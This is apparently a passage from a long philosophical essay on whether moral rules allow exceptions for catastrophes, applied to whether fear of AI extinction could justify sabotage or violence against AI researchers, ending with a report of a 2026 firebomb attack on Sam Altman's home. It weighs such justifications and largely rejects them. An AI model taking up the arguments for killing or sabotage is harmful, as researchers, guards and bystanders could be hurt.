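The philosopher David Gauthier had defended a similar view since the 1970s, most fully in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), where he tried to derive morality from self-interest. As MacIntosh outlines the argument in *Two Gauthiers?*, a constrained maximiser keeps agreements with people who are disposed to keep theirs, even when cheating would be advantageous. Gauthier thinks it is rational to become such a person, because others will then cooperate with you, and that it is then rational to keep those agreements.

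*Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) uses an example adapted from David Hume. A farmer's crops will be ready next week, and his neighbour's a fortnight from now. He is about to retire to Florida, so he would lose nothing by breaking his word to her. Suppose that each farmer gains 10 from being helped with a harvest and loses 4 by helping. If they help each other, each gains 6. He would gain 10 by accepting her help and then leaving, but he is a poor liar, and she will help only if he sincerely assures her that he will help in return. He can't do that if he expects to have a better reason to leave. So if he always does whatever is best from that moment on, he harvests alone and gains nothing.

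Gauthier concludes that the farmer should choose between whole courses of action. The farmer can't plan to give a sincere assurance and then break it, because the plan would make the assurance insincere. The best course he can choose includes helping his neighbour and is worth 6. Gauthier says the aim doesn't have to be selfish, so an activist trying to save humanity could reason the same way about people whose help he needs.

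Gauthier's theory also releases people from some commitments. According to MacIntosh (2022), one of Gauthier's criteria is that you should never act on an intention if doing so leaves you worse off than if you had never formed it. The farmer still has to help, since he ends up with 6 instead of nothing. But suppose an engineer promises to keep a project secret, and her own work then makes it far more dangerous. If her silence would leave the world worse off than if she had never promised, Gauthier's criterion releases her.

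Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, accepts that it can be rational to make yourself trustworthy, but denies that this makes it rational to act on that disposition. He imagines two people on a desert island, neither of whom can hide what they are like. One keeps trying to enslave the other by threatening to set off a bomb, so the other protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first man threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Parfit thinks the second man was sensible to become someone who ignores threats, but that it would be absurd for him to ignore this one and die over a coconut.

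Gauthier could reply that it is rational to act on a disposition only while having it is useful. But Parfit points out that it could then still be rational to break a promise. Being trustworthy is useful while other people are deciding whether to rely on you. Once they have decided, you may be better off losing the disposition just long enough to break your promise in secret. The farmer, for example, could stop being trustworthy as soon as his own harvest was in.

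### Kavka's toxin puzzle

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) gives another reason to doubt that a useful intention makes the intended act rational. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check for the intention, and if you have it, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning. After that, you are free not to drink.

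Most people would accept a day's illness for a million dollars. But by the afternoon you will already have the money, if you are going to get it, and will have no reason to drink the toxin. You know this at midnight, so it is very hard to intend to drink it. Kavka concludes that we can't intend whatever we like, any more than we can believe whatever we like. To intend an act, we need reasons to do it, and a reward for intending to do it isn't one of them.

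The confessor has the same problem if she values secrecy only because it brings killers to her. By the time a killer starts to talk, she already has that benefit. If she can foresee that she will then have more reason to call the police than to keep quiet, it is hard for her to promise silence sincerely.

In Kavka's toxin puzzle, Gauthier argues that you should drink the toxin, because intending to drink and then doing so is the best course you can choose. Levy objects, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, that an act doesn't become rational just because it was rational to intend it. Functional decision theory, like Gauthier, would recommend drinking if the scanner detected your intention by predicting whether you would drink.

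Kavka's terms rule out arranging any outside incentive to drink, such as a promise to someone who won't release you from it. Such a promise would still give you a reason to drink after the money arrived. Similarly, a priest who believes that betraying a confidence wrongs the person who trusted him still has a reason to stay silent after the confession. He can therefore promise silence more easily than a consequentialist who merely wishes she were the kind of person who kept secrets.

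### Two levels of moral thinking

In 2008, two of Yudkowsky's readers noticed that his view resembled the two-level theory of the philosopher R. M. Hare. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare imagined an archangel who knows everything, thinks instantly and has no selfish bias, and so can always work out the best act. He contrasted the archangel with someone who can only follow simple rules, and thought real people were a mixture of the two. In his view, people should live by fairly simple rules, learned so well that they feel guilty about breaking them. They should save critical thinking, which weighs consequences as the archangel would, mainly for calm reflection about which rules to have and for cases in which the rules conflict. One of the readers remarked that Yudkowsky had replaced the archangel with a well-designed AI, which he would trust to sacrifice one person to save five.

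In *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism* (1956), J. J. C. Smart had already objected to obeying rules in this way. If following a rule gives the best result in 99 cases out of 100, you have a good reason to follow it when you can't tell which case you are in. But if you know you are in the hundredth case, Smart calls obeying the rule "rule-worship". In his example, a man dying on a desert island makes his companion promise to give his gold to a jockey club. The companion is rescued alone and gives it to a hospital instead. Smart thinks this is right, since nobody else will ever know about the promise.

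Hare can reply that people almost never know that they are in the hundredth case, but that doesn't help the person this section supposes, who does know. Hare's archangel would break the rule in that person's position. Hare's theory explains why we should want people to have a strong habit of keeping promises, but it doesn't give that person a reason to keep this one. Functional decision theory might give the dying man's companion a reason to keep his promise if the dying man could read his character, because the dying man would then have told him about the gold only if he expected him to keep his word.

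Bernard Williams doubted that one person could think on both levels. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), he argued that people's moral dispositions shape how they see a situation, so they can't treat those dispositions as mere devices for producing good results and still expect them to work. For example, a priest who regards the seal of confession as sacred doesn't ask whether it is useful today. If he comes to regard it as just a useful habit, he may ask that question when a killer confesses to him, and the habit may not hold.

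People do sometimes manage to separate whether a rule is justified from whether to follow it. A judge can apply a law that she would vote to repeal. But she has colleagues and an appeal court to correct her, and usually only one case is at stake. This separation would be much harder for an activist who believes that everyone is about to die. If he has spent years telling himself that he keeps promises only because doing so saves the most lives, he already has an argument for breaking one whenever he thinks that would save more.

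### Exceptions that must stay secret

Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, accepted that secrecy can make an act right that would otherwise be wrong. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he reasoned that an exception to a rule might do good if a few careful people made it, but harm if everybody copied them. He thought utilitarians should keep this opinion mostly to themselves. Williams called this "Government House utilitarianism", comparing it to colonial officials who hid their real principles from the people they ruled.

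De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2010) defend Sidgwick in *Secrecy in Consequentialism*. They argue that doing something and recommending it in public are different acts with different consequences, so one may be right when the other is wrong. They apply this to a doctor who kills a patient for his organs without anyone finding out. They accept that consequentialism would require her to do it, but say that nobody should recommend it. In their view, the killing seems unacceptable because it is one of the rare acts that are right only in perfect secrecy.

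Even people who normally judge acts by their results may reject this reasoning. A reader commenting on *Deontologist Envy* (ozymandias, 2017) considered a secret lottery in which doctors murder patients for their organs. The reader knew the usual arguments about the risk of discovery, but rejected the lottery simply because "a conspiracy of murder-doctors is bad".

Secret exceptions also become harder to use once people know about the theory. If listeners can't tell which campaigners privately make an exception for saving the world, they have to doubt all of them, just as outsiders avoid a whole movement because a few members are unreliable. In *Prices or Bindings?*, Yudkowsky warns that if others can guess you would lie when the fate of the world is at stake, they will have no reason to believe you when it is.

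The same suspicion can fall on Yudkowsky. One Less Wrong reader reasoned that he may already be pretending to be less calculating than he is, since it might be in his interest to seem so. Sidgwick advised secrecy in a published book, and people worried about AI discuss in public whether the ends justify the means. Readers of these discussions have reason to wonder whether a participant's promise has a hidden exception, and a hidden exception works much better for someone whom nobody suspects of holding a theory that allows one.

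### When nobody is relying on you

*Deontologist Envy* criticises consequentialists who want the security of moral rules without becoming deontologists. When ozymandias defended harsh political tactics, such as mocking people for racist remarks, consequentialist friends would ask, "but what if your political opponents did that?" The question matters to a consequentialist only if restraint on one side leads to restraint on the other. Ozymandias argues that it rarely does, and that it might even make opponents less restrained, because they could come to see kindness as something only the other side believes in.

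According to ozymandias, a better reason for restraint is that people who do terrible things usually think they are doing good, as ordinary Stalinists did. But ozymandias argues that this can't be the whole of morality. Stalinists who won't give up Stalinism would do best to stay at home and do nothing, but other people have to act, and so risk being wrong. The essay still accepts something close to ethical injunctions against self-deception and against violence towards non-violent people. But ozymandias sees no point in asking what would happen if opponents behaved the same way, since they will do as they like regardless.

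Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar distinction when they explain functional decision theory. If two calculators work out 6,288 + 1,048, both will show 7,336, even on opposite sides of the world, because they are doing the same sum. If both happen to be pink, buying one in green instead would not have changed the colour of the other. The driver's prediction and the hitchhiker's choice are linked in the same way as the two answers. A political opponent who would have behaved badly anyway is not responding to your choices.

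The argument for keeping a rule is therefore strongest when someone decides what to do by predicting what you will do. For example, this is how an employee decides whether to tell a journalist about a failed safety test, and how an AI company decides whether to slow down if its rival promises to do the same. The argument gets weaker as these predictions become less accurate. Suppose the man planning to destroy humanity can't tell one confessor from another, so he has a 30% chance of coming whether the confessor would stay silent or report him. Silence still prevents 15% of such plots, but reporting now prevents 27%.

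The argument applies even less to harming people who have never heard of you. One reader asked what Yudkowsky would have thought of the sinking of the ferry *Hydro* if Knut Haukelid had been allowed aboard only after promising not to harm the ship. Haukelid would then have had a reason to keep his word, because the watchman would have relied on it in letting him stay. But the passengers who drowned would have boarded whatever sort of man he was. If killing them was wrong, it must have been for another reason, perhaps because of what he owed them as innocent people or how often people wrongly think such a killing is necessary.

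## Do moral rules have exceptions for catastrophes?

Deontologists think the passengers on the *Hydro* had a claim not to be killed, regardless of Haukelid's character or what their deaths might achieve. Absolutists among them say nothing can override that claim. Threshold deontologists say it can be overridden if enough people would otherwise die, and the certain death of eight billion people would pass any threshold they are likely to set.

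### Kant and Anscombe

In *On a Supposed Right to Lie from Philanthropy* (1797), Immanuel Kant considers a murderer who asks whether the friend he is chasing is hiding in your house. You can't avoid answering, and Kant says you must not lie. He thinks a lie wrongs humanity in general, because contracts and laws depend on people being able to believe what others declare. He also holds the liar responsible for whatever follows. If you say your friend has gone out, and he has climbed out a window without your knowing, the murderer may leave and meet him in the street. You would then share responsibility for his death. If you had told the truth, you would have done nothing wrong, even if the murderer had found your friend in the cellar. Most readers reject this, since it is much easier to foresee what a murderer will do with the truth than a chance meeting in the street.

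The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) names absolutism about catastrophes after Kant because he endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish", although in his own paraphrase only the world's rogues perish. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he also rejected the maxim that one man should die to save a whole people, arguing that human life on earth has no value once justice is gone. Anyone who accepts this claim can fully answer the argument that moral rules may be broken to prevent extinction, but few people accept it, and the eight billion people who would die might reasonably object to it.

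Elizabeth Anscombe was as strict as Kant about killing. In 1956 she opposed Oxford's plan to give an honorary degree to Harry Truman, who had ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In her pamphlet *Mr Truman's Degree*, she argued that choosing to kill innocent people as a means to an end is always murder. She acknowledged the obvious challenge, a choice between boiling one baby and letting a disaster befall a million people. Two years later, in *Modern Moral Philosophy*, she wrote that anyone who thinks it an open question whether to execute an innocent person "shows a corrupt mind", and she declined to argue with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as an impatient restatement of Kant's absolutism.

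Anscombe had a better argument about Truman's actual choice. His defenders said the bombs had saved many lives by making an invasion of Japan unnecessary. She replied that the Allies needed an invasion only because they insisted on unconditional surrender. Her reply is a good reason to ask who has ruled out the other options when a choice is presented as one between murder and catastrophe, though it doesn't show that such a choice could never arise.

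Many absolutists also allow some acts that kill innocent people. They accept the doctrine of double effect, which forbids intending an innocent person's death, as an end or as a means, but sometimes allows an act that one merely foresees will cause it. For example, a pilot may bomb an arms factory knowing that some neighbours will die, if the good at stake is great enough, but may not bomb the neighbours to frighten the government. On this view, murdering an AI researcher to deter others is always wrong, but burning down a data centre with a guard inside might not be, because the arsonist doesn't need the guard to die. Critics doubt that anyone can clearly distinguish intended deaths from merely foreseen ones, and worry that people will evade the rule by redescribing what they intend.

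### Threshold deontology

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) argues that people's rights limit what anyone may do to them, even for excellent ends. In a footnote, he asks whether these limits are absolute or whether one may violate them to avoid "catastrophic moral horror", and says he hopes largely to avoid the question.

The legal philosopher Michael Moore, who called himself a threshold deontologist, argued in *Torture and the Balance of Evils* (1989) that moral rules do have exceptions for catastrophes. As Larry Alexander explains in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000), Moore thinks you may not torture or kill an innocent person to save two or three others from the same fate. But he thinks the act becomes permissible, and may even be a duty, if it would save enough people, especially if it averts something horrible instead of just making people better off.

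The threshold for breaking a moral rule may be the same for every rule or may rise with the seriousness of the wrong. A rising threshold fits ordinary judgement better, since saving one stranger's life seems to justify breaking a lunch appointment but not cutting off someone's hand. If the threshold rises, an activist with a good enough reason to lie may still be far from having a good enough reason to kill.

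Moore thinks people's freedom to pursue their own lives also has a threshold. Ordinarily, you may keep your savings and your career even if you could do more good without them, but not when the consequences are bad enough. So if AI is dangerous enough to justify sabotage, the saboteur was probably already obliged to give up his salary some time ago. Someone who has noticed only the threshold that lets him harm other people should be suspicious of his reasoning.

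### One life short

Alexander objects that any particular threshold is arbitrary. If 1,000 lives are enough to justify torturing an innocent person, why not 900 or 2,000?

He also shows that a threshold gives strange results in cases close to it. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 lives, and a flood is about to drown 999 people in a valley. You could stop it by killing an innocent man, but 999 deaths are too few to permit that. So you drag a passer-by into the valley, which brings the number in danger to 1,000. Now you may kill the man, and everyone in the valley survives, including the passer-by. Putting one more person in danger seems to have made the killing permissible.

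A threshold deontologist can reply that people you have put in danger for this purpose don't count, but a similar jump occurs even when you have endangered no one. Suppose consequentialism applies in full once 1,000 lives are at stake. Then you may not kill anyone to save 999 people, but you may kill 999 to save 1,000. You could avoid this jump by requiring 1,000 lives saved for each person killed, however large the numbers. But the view then gives the same answers as a consequentialism that counts each killing as a thousand deaths, and it is hard to see what is left of the idea that killing is forbidden.

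Moore's defenders often compare the threshold to a heap of sand. Nobody can say which grain turns a few grains into a heap, yet heaps exist. This answers the complaint that the line is vague, but not the complaint that it has no rationale. In *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), Moore describes Alexander's worry that thresholds are alien additions to deontology, which deontologists adopt only to escape counterexamples. He replies that the same principle applies on both sides of the line, because the more stringent obligation always wins. When few lives are at stake, the duty not to kill is stronger than the duty to rescue. But the duty to rescue grows with the number of people in danger, and the threshold is the point where it becomes the stronger duty. This explains why there should be a threshold somewhere, though Moore still can't say where.

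The exact threshold hardly matters for extinction, because eight billion certain deaths would exceed a threshold of 900, 1,000 or 2,000. The more important question is what has to be certain before a moral rule may be broken.

### Dirty hands and supreme emergency

Michael Walzer describes politicians who must sometimes do wrong to do right. In *Political Action: The Problem of Dirty Hands* (1973), he imagines a new leader who has promised to end a colonial war. The leader's forces capture a rebel who knows, or probably knows, where bombs are hidden in apartment buildings across the city. The leader believes torture is always wrong, but he orders it anyway to save the residents. Walzer thinks he was right to give the order but is also guilty for it. We should want leaders who would feel that guilt, because a leader who felt none would torture too easily.

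The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it odd to condemn an act and praise the person who did it, since someone deciding what to do can't tell whether to avoid the wrong or seek the praise. Walzer's answer is partly about punishment. He admires the assassins in Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, who kill a Russian official and accept that they must die for it, and he regrets that nobody makes politicians face similar punishment. But a willingness to be punished is only evidence of sincerity, not evidence that the killing did any good.

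In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Walzer argues that a government may deliberately kill enemy civilians only in a supreme emergency, when the danger is both close and of an unusual and horrifying kind. He thinks the threat of a Nazi victory in Europe qualified, but the threat of an ordinary military defeat does not.

His test case is Britain's bombing of German cities, which aimed at residential areas and, by his figures, killed some 300,000 people. He thinks the bombing may have been defensible while Britain fought alone and had no other way to strike at Germany, but that the emergency passed once the Soviet Union and the United States had joined the war. Most of the bombs fell after that, including those that destroyed Dresden in February 1945.

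The case shows that an exception can continue after the reason for it has gone. By 1942, Britain had built a bomber force, trained its crews and got used to the policy, and nobody had a duty to announce that the emergency was over. It is doubtful that even the early raids met Walzer's conditions. A British government study in 1941 found that only about one in three of the crews who claimed to have attacked their targets had dropped their bombs within five miles of them. But Walzer doesn't demand a high chance of success, because he accepts that leaders facing such a danger may have to gamble. This is the most permissive part of his view for anyone who thinks AI is as great a danger as Nazism, although he was writing about governments, not private citizens.

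### A rule for disasters

The philosopher Brad Hooker defends an exception for catastrophes on consequentialist grounds. In *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), he argues that an act is wrong if the best moral code would forbid it. The best code is the one that would have the greatest expected value if the overwhelming majority of each new generation accepted it, taking into account the burden of teaching it. Such a code would forbid killing, stealing and breaking promises, because people would live in fear if their neighbours did these things whenever it seemed useful. But it would also require people to prevent disasters, even if that meant breaking another rule.

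Critics say the disaster clause makes rule consequentialism collapse into ordinary consequentialism, since a person could call any bad result a disaster. Hooker replies that the clause covers only great losses, so it doesn't permit breaking a promise just to do slightly more good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a different difficulty. If killing someone is wrong because a code that allowed it would have worse results for society, it is unclear why the victim in particular has a complaint.

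Hooker's test gives more guidance here than the word "disaster" suggests, because the clause has to be one that nearly everybody could hold. If it let people kill to prevent whatever they believed to be a catastrophe, it would authorise killing by people who fear AI, people who regard abortion as mass murder, and people who think a halt to AI would condemn millions of patients to die of curable diseases. These people would sometimes kill one another, so the best code would probably restrict the clause to dangers that other people can recognise too, such as a fire or an invading army. It might well let someone break a window to reach a fire extinguisher, but it would be much less likely to let them shoot a computer scientist.

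### The ticking bomb

Philosophers often defend exceptions with the ticking bomb case, in which a prisoner has hidden a nuclear device and only torture will make him reveal where. In *Torture* (1978), Henry Shue conceded that he could see no way to deny that torture would be permissible in a case exactly like that. But he doubted that we could learn much from it about real cases, because "artificial cases make bad ethics". He thought torture should remain illegal, and that anyone who used it in such an emergency should have to justify it in court.

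Shue later regretted the concession. *Torture in Dreamland* (2006) argues that the case misleads people by assuming that the torturers have the right prisoner and that he gives accurate information in time. The case also leaves out the organisation that produces competent torturers, who need training, practice and colleagues, and who would not stop after a single case. David Luban's *Liberalism, Torture, and the Ticking Bomb* (2005) makes similar criticisms. Real interrogators rarely know that there is a bomb or that they are holding the right man, so Luban asks whether permission to torture one prisoner who certainly knows would extend to torturing fifty because one of them might.

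A legal ban may restrain governments less than Shue hoped. *Rule Utilitarian and Deontologist Perspectives* cites research showing that countries that sign anti-torture treaties are no less likely to use torture. This weakens the case for relying on a ban, but it doesn't make the ticking-bomb scenario more realistic.

Stipulating that torture will save the city hides how many conditions must hold at once. There must be a bomb, it must be about to go off, the prisoner must know where it is, he must tell the truth in time, no other method can work, and someone must then be able to disarm it. If each of these six conditions is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all of them hold is about 26%. If each is 50% likely, the chance is under 2%.

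A saboteur who wants to justify destroying a data centre must make at least as many assumptions: that the model being trained there would soon kill everyone, that destroying the building would stop it, that other companies would not build the same thing a few months later, that lawful methods would be too slow, and that the attack would not make governments or companies behave more dangerously. Someone who says, "Suppose you knew that this would save the world," is asking listeners to grant all of this before the argument starts, so people who agree about the imaginary case can still disagree about every real one.

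### Expected harm or known harm?

The threshold deontologist has to decide how to treat these probabilities, and one option is to count expected lives. If a person may kill to save 1,000 lives for certain, perhaps he may also kill for a one-in-a-million chance of saving eight billion, since that chance saves 8,000 lives in expectation.

Many philosophers would find this the natural way to extend the view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* models a threshold of 1,000 lives by treating a killing as 1,000 times as bad as letting someone die and maximising expected value. Michael Huemer, in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010), recommends something similar for acts that might break a rule. On his view, a 10% chance of committing a wrong has a tenth of the weight of committing it for certain.

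With extinction at stake, however, this leaves almost nothing of the rule, because anyone who can imagine a way in which a murder might help would have permission to commit it. A one-in-eight-million chance of saving all eight billion people reaches a threshold of 1,000 expected lives. Raising the threshold to a million lives doesn't help much, since a one-in-8,000 chance is then enough. Requiring even a one-in-eight chance would take a threshold of a billion lives, which would make it wrong to kill one person to save 900 million for certain. If future generations count as well, the required probabilities are smaller still.

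The alternative is to count only known harm. One may then break the rule only if the catastrophe is close and almost certain, no innocent act would prevent it, and breaking the rule probably would. Hardly any claimed AI emergency meets these conditions. AI researchers' estimates of 10% are far from near-certainty, and they cover years, not days. Yudkowsky is close to certain of the catastrophe, but he doesn't believe an unethical act would prevent it.

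This version can be too strict. Suppose there really is a 50% chance that a machine will kill everyone tonight, and that killing one innocent person would certainly stop it. A rule that requires near-certainty would forbid the killing, even though the killing would have a 50% chance of saving eight billion people. A threshold deontologist who would kill one person to save 1,000 for certain can hardly accept that result.

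If the value of saving lives levels off, killing an innocent person can be justified for a roughly even chance of saving everyone but not for a one-in-a-million chance. Suppose that saving 1,000 people is worth 50 points, saving all eight billion is worth just under 100, and killing an innocent person subtracts 50. The killing is then justified only if it is certain to save more than 1,000 people or has a slightly better than even chance of saving everyone. A one-in-a-million chance of saving everyone is worth less than a thousandth of a point.

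The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why scales that cap the value of good results are hard to accept. Saving Carol doesn't seem to matter less because somebody has already saved Alice and Bob. On the scale above, you should also prefer saving 1,000 people for certain to a 49% chance of saving everyone on Earth, which is absurd. A deontologist could use the capped scale only when deciding whether to wrong somebody, and count lives in the ordinary way when choosing between acts that wrong nobody. She would have to explain the difference, perhaps by saying that a remote chance of helping people is a reason to help them but not enough to excuse killing someone else.

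Others would ignore very small probabilities. But small probabilities add up, and the cut-off is as arbitrary as Alexander thought the threshold was. If everyone ignored small probabilities, nobody would do the modest, lawful work that might reduce the risk if thousands of people did it. Again, the idea is more plausible if it applies only to small probabilities used as excuses for breaking a rule.

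The probabilities are also vague. Someone may be unable to say whether an act of sabotage would save 8,000 expected lives or lose 2,000. On some theories of how to choose with imprecise estimates, an act is permissible if even one reasonable estimate favours it, so nearly every desperate plan would qualify. A deontologist can instead require that an act pass the threshold on every reasonable estimate before she will wrong anyone. This seems right from the victim's point of view, because he would otherwise die for a guess that the evidence doesn't support.

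Doubt about which moral theory is true raises the same problem. Suppose a woman is 99% sure that murder is wrong whatever the stakes, and gives consequentialism the other 1%. If she weights each theory by its probability, the 8,000 expected lives still count as 80 on the consequentialist side. Whether those 80 lives outweigh the prohibition depends on how many lives it would take to equal the wrong of a murder, and the two theories may have no common scale for that comparison. If she always follows the theory with the bigger numbers, she is in practice a consequentialist, even though she is almost sure that consequentialism is false.

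### What absolutists can say about risk

Absolutists hold that no benefit can justify breaking a moral rule, but they also have to decide what to do when they aren't sure whether an act would break one. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised this problem in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006).

An absolutist who forbids killing innocent people must set a limit on the risk of doing so. Forbidding any risk would mean nobody may drive a friend to the airport, and if the rule forbade only certain killing, it would almost never apply, because almost nothing is certain. Jackson and Smith show a problem with setting a limit in between. Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can stop them only by shooting them. You may shoot a skier who is doing it on purpose, but never one who doesn't realise the danger. Suppose the limit is a 10% risk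 of killing an innocent skier, and each skier has an 8% chance of being innocent. You may shoot either one, but the chance that at least one is innocent is about 15% (1 − 0.92²), so it seems you may not shoot both. Killing both with one bullet would then be forbidden, even though each of two separate shots would be allowed.

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied in 2008 that the limit should apply to the risk for each person, not to the total. Neither skier faces a risk of more than 8%. Huemer answers with the case of a soldier who can end a war in two ways. He can shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being a civilian, or he can destroy one of ten cities, chosen at random by a computer, and kill a million civilians. Each civilian in those cities faces only a 10% risk, so a limit of 10% per person would require the soldier to destroy a city rather than shoot the man.

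The problem arises for sabotage too. An absolutist might permit setting a fire that has a 2% chance of killing a night guard. If fifty people each set such a fire in a different place, there is about a 64% chance that at least one guard dies, although none of the fifty has broken the rule. Huemer concludes that it is better to give up absolutism and accept that any moral reason can be outweighed. But his solution multiplies the weights of reasons by probabilities, which makes the threshold very easy to pass when the stakes are extinction. Neither view gives a satisfactory account of risk, and the absolutist's difficulties don't by themselves support killing for a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe.

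### Are AI developers liable to defensive harm?

Limits on risk also apply to AI companies. If a 2% chance of killing one guard needs a justification, a 10% chance of killing everyone needs a much better one. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed in 2003 that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. A critic can fairly say that the companies didn't ask the public, and that people who will never own shares in them face the same danger as shareholders.

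The most serious argument for violence is the argument from self-defense, because it needs no exception to the rule against killing innocent people. If a man were about to press a button that would kill everyone, and shooting him were the only way to stop him, almost everyone except pacifists would allow it. Philosophers say that such a man is liable to defensive harm, meaning that he has lost his usual right against it, so shooting him doesn't wrong him. Someone who believes that AI researchers are in the same position will think that attacking them is self-defense.

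Jeff McMahan, in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* (2005), thinks a person can be liable even if they bear little responsibility for a threat. He imagines a careful driver whose well-maintained car goes out of control and heads towards a pedestrian. The driver isn't to blame, but McMahan considers him liable because he chose to do something that carries a slight risk to others. By that standard, a researcher who knows her work might kill people seems more clearly liable than the driver.

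But the driver's car is about to hit someone, while the researcher's work may never hurt anybody, and she may be doing it to make AI safer. McMahan also denies that small contributions to an unjust war usually make civilians liable to attack. If responsibility for a share of the expected harm were enough to make someone liable, far too many people would be. A 10% risk of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths. Divided equally among a million engineers, investors, chip workers and paying customers, that is 800 deaths each, which would make someone who pays for a chatbot a legitimate target.

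Even a clearly liable person isn't fair game. Defensive force has to be proportionate, and it has to be necessary, so that you may not shoot an attacker if you could safely lock the door. It also has to have some prospect of working. McMahan builds these limits into liability itself, so that a person isn't liable to harm that would do no good. Others, including Helen Frowe, keep necessity separate from liability, but they still need a reason to inflict the harm. If a company would replace a murdered researcher within a month, killing her wouldn't defend anyone. It would only punish her, and without a trial. (Whether violence could ever slow AI down is the subject of the next section.)

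Anscombe would have objected at an earlier step. She allowed that people engaged in a serious injustice are not innocent in the relevant sense, but she thought only public authorities and those acting under them may deliberately choose to kill them. One reason to agree with her is that a private defender has to decide who the aggressor is. AI researchers disagree about which projects increase the danger, so he may shoot someone who is reducing it.

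### The ferry *Hydro*

The sinking of the *Hydro* on 20 February 1944 shares many features with the situation AI activists imagine they are in, including a new technology, an enormous threat and innocent people in the way. The 18 dead are usually counted as 14 Norwegians and four Germans, though accounts differ. *Ethical Injunctions* gives the number of survivors as 29.

The saboteurs took more care than most people who claim to be acting in an emergency. They considered other ways of destroying the heavy water. They chose a Sunday crossing because fewer people would be on board, and timed the explosion for deep water, where nobody could recover the drums. They also asked their superiors in London, who told them the result was worth the harm and to go ahead, so the decision didn't depend on one frightened man's estimate.

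An absolutist needn't condemn Haukelid's team for the passengers' deaths. The team wanted to sink the drums, and the deaths did nothing to help. Under the doctrine of double effect, the deaths were a side effect that a great enough good might justify. Kant would have objected more to the story Haukelid told the watchman, if he meant it to deceive. The British raids on German cities served the same cause, but they are much harder for an absolutist to excuse because they aimed at the people who lived there.

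For a threshold deontologist, the answer depends on whether expected harm counts. Suppose there was a 1% chance that the shipment would give Germany a bomb, and that the bomb would have killed a million people. The sinking then saved 10,000 lives in expectation, which passes a threshold of 1,000. If only known harm counts, the sinking fails, because no one in 1944 could have called a German bomb nearly certain. A nuclear-armed Hitler clearly meets Walzer's condition that the danger be horrifying, but it is doubtful that the danger was close, as Walzer also requires.

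Germany was not in fact close to building a bomb. The German army had given up control of the nuclear project in 1942, when it concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. Early in 1945, German physicists at Haigerloch were still trying to build a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction. Their last attempt failed, and the reactor would have needed to be about half as large again to work. The heavy water from the *Hydro* might have helped, but even with a small working reactor they would still have been years from a weapon.

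Allied leaders didn't know this in February 1944, and it would be unfair to judge the saboteurs by what investigators learned later. Yudkowsky has doubts about the German bomb, but writes that he "can't say a word against it". He may be right, given what the Allies knew. But they had spies, physicists and a government to weigh the evidence, and they still greatly overestimated the danger. Someone planning to kill to prevent an AI catastrophe would have far less to rely on.

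## Does belief in extinction justify violence, and would violence work?

On 10 April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. It set fire to a gate and hurt nobody. Later that morning police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. Security staff said he had told them he was there to burn the building down and kill anyone inside.

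In *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), an FBI agent alleges that officers found Moreno-Gama carrying a document he had apparently written. In it he allegedly said that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and that since he was going to urge others to kill, he had to "lead by example" and show that he was sincere. One part discussed "our impending extinction", and another was a letter to Altman in case he survived.

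State prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with two counts of attempted murder and several other felonies (SF District Attorney, *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder*, 2026). He pleaded not guilty in May. The state charges carry 19 years to life in prison, and he also faces two federal charges (AP, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty*, 2026). His public defender, Diamond Ward, said he had publicly supported peaceful measures against AI, had acted because of a mental health crisis, and did not want to harm anyone. In June, Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026) reported that police were looking into whether he had help.

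At a hearing on 8 July, Ward said he had been suffering from acute psychosis. The court heard that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, which offers treatment instead of prosecution, but the defence wasn't asking for it at that stage. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). No court had yet decided whether he did what prosecutors allege, or why.

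Moreno-Gama had been in contact with two protest groups. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) describes the questions both groups then faced. PauseAI wants to halt the development of advanced AI until safety measures catch up. In its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), it condemned all violence and said Moreno-Gama had joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. He was never a formal member. Stop AI, which wants a permanent ban, said he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned. He stopped posting after the group told him it would, according to Duffy.

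Other organisations that warn about extinction also condemned the attack. The Future of Life Institute called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). Some people on social media cheered and compared the attacker to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of killing the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in 2024. Much of the approval seems to have come from people with no particular interest in extinction. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who has written about AI risk for years, said in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* (2026) that the scariest reaction he knew of was in the comments on an Instagram post, where ordinary people were encouraging more violence for reasons unrelated to extinction.

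### Earlier and later threats

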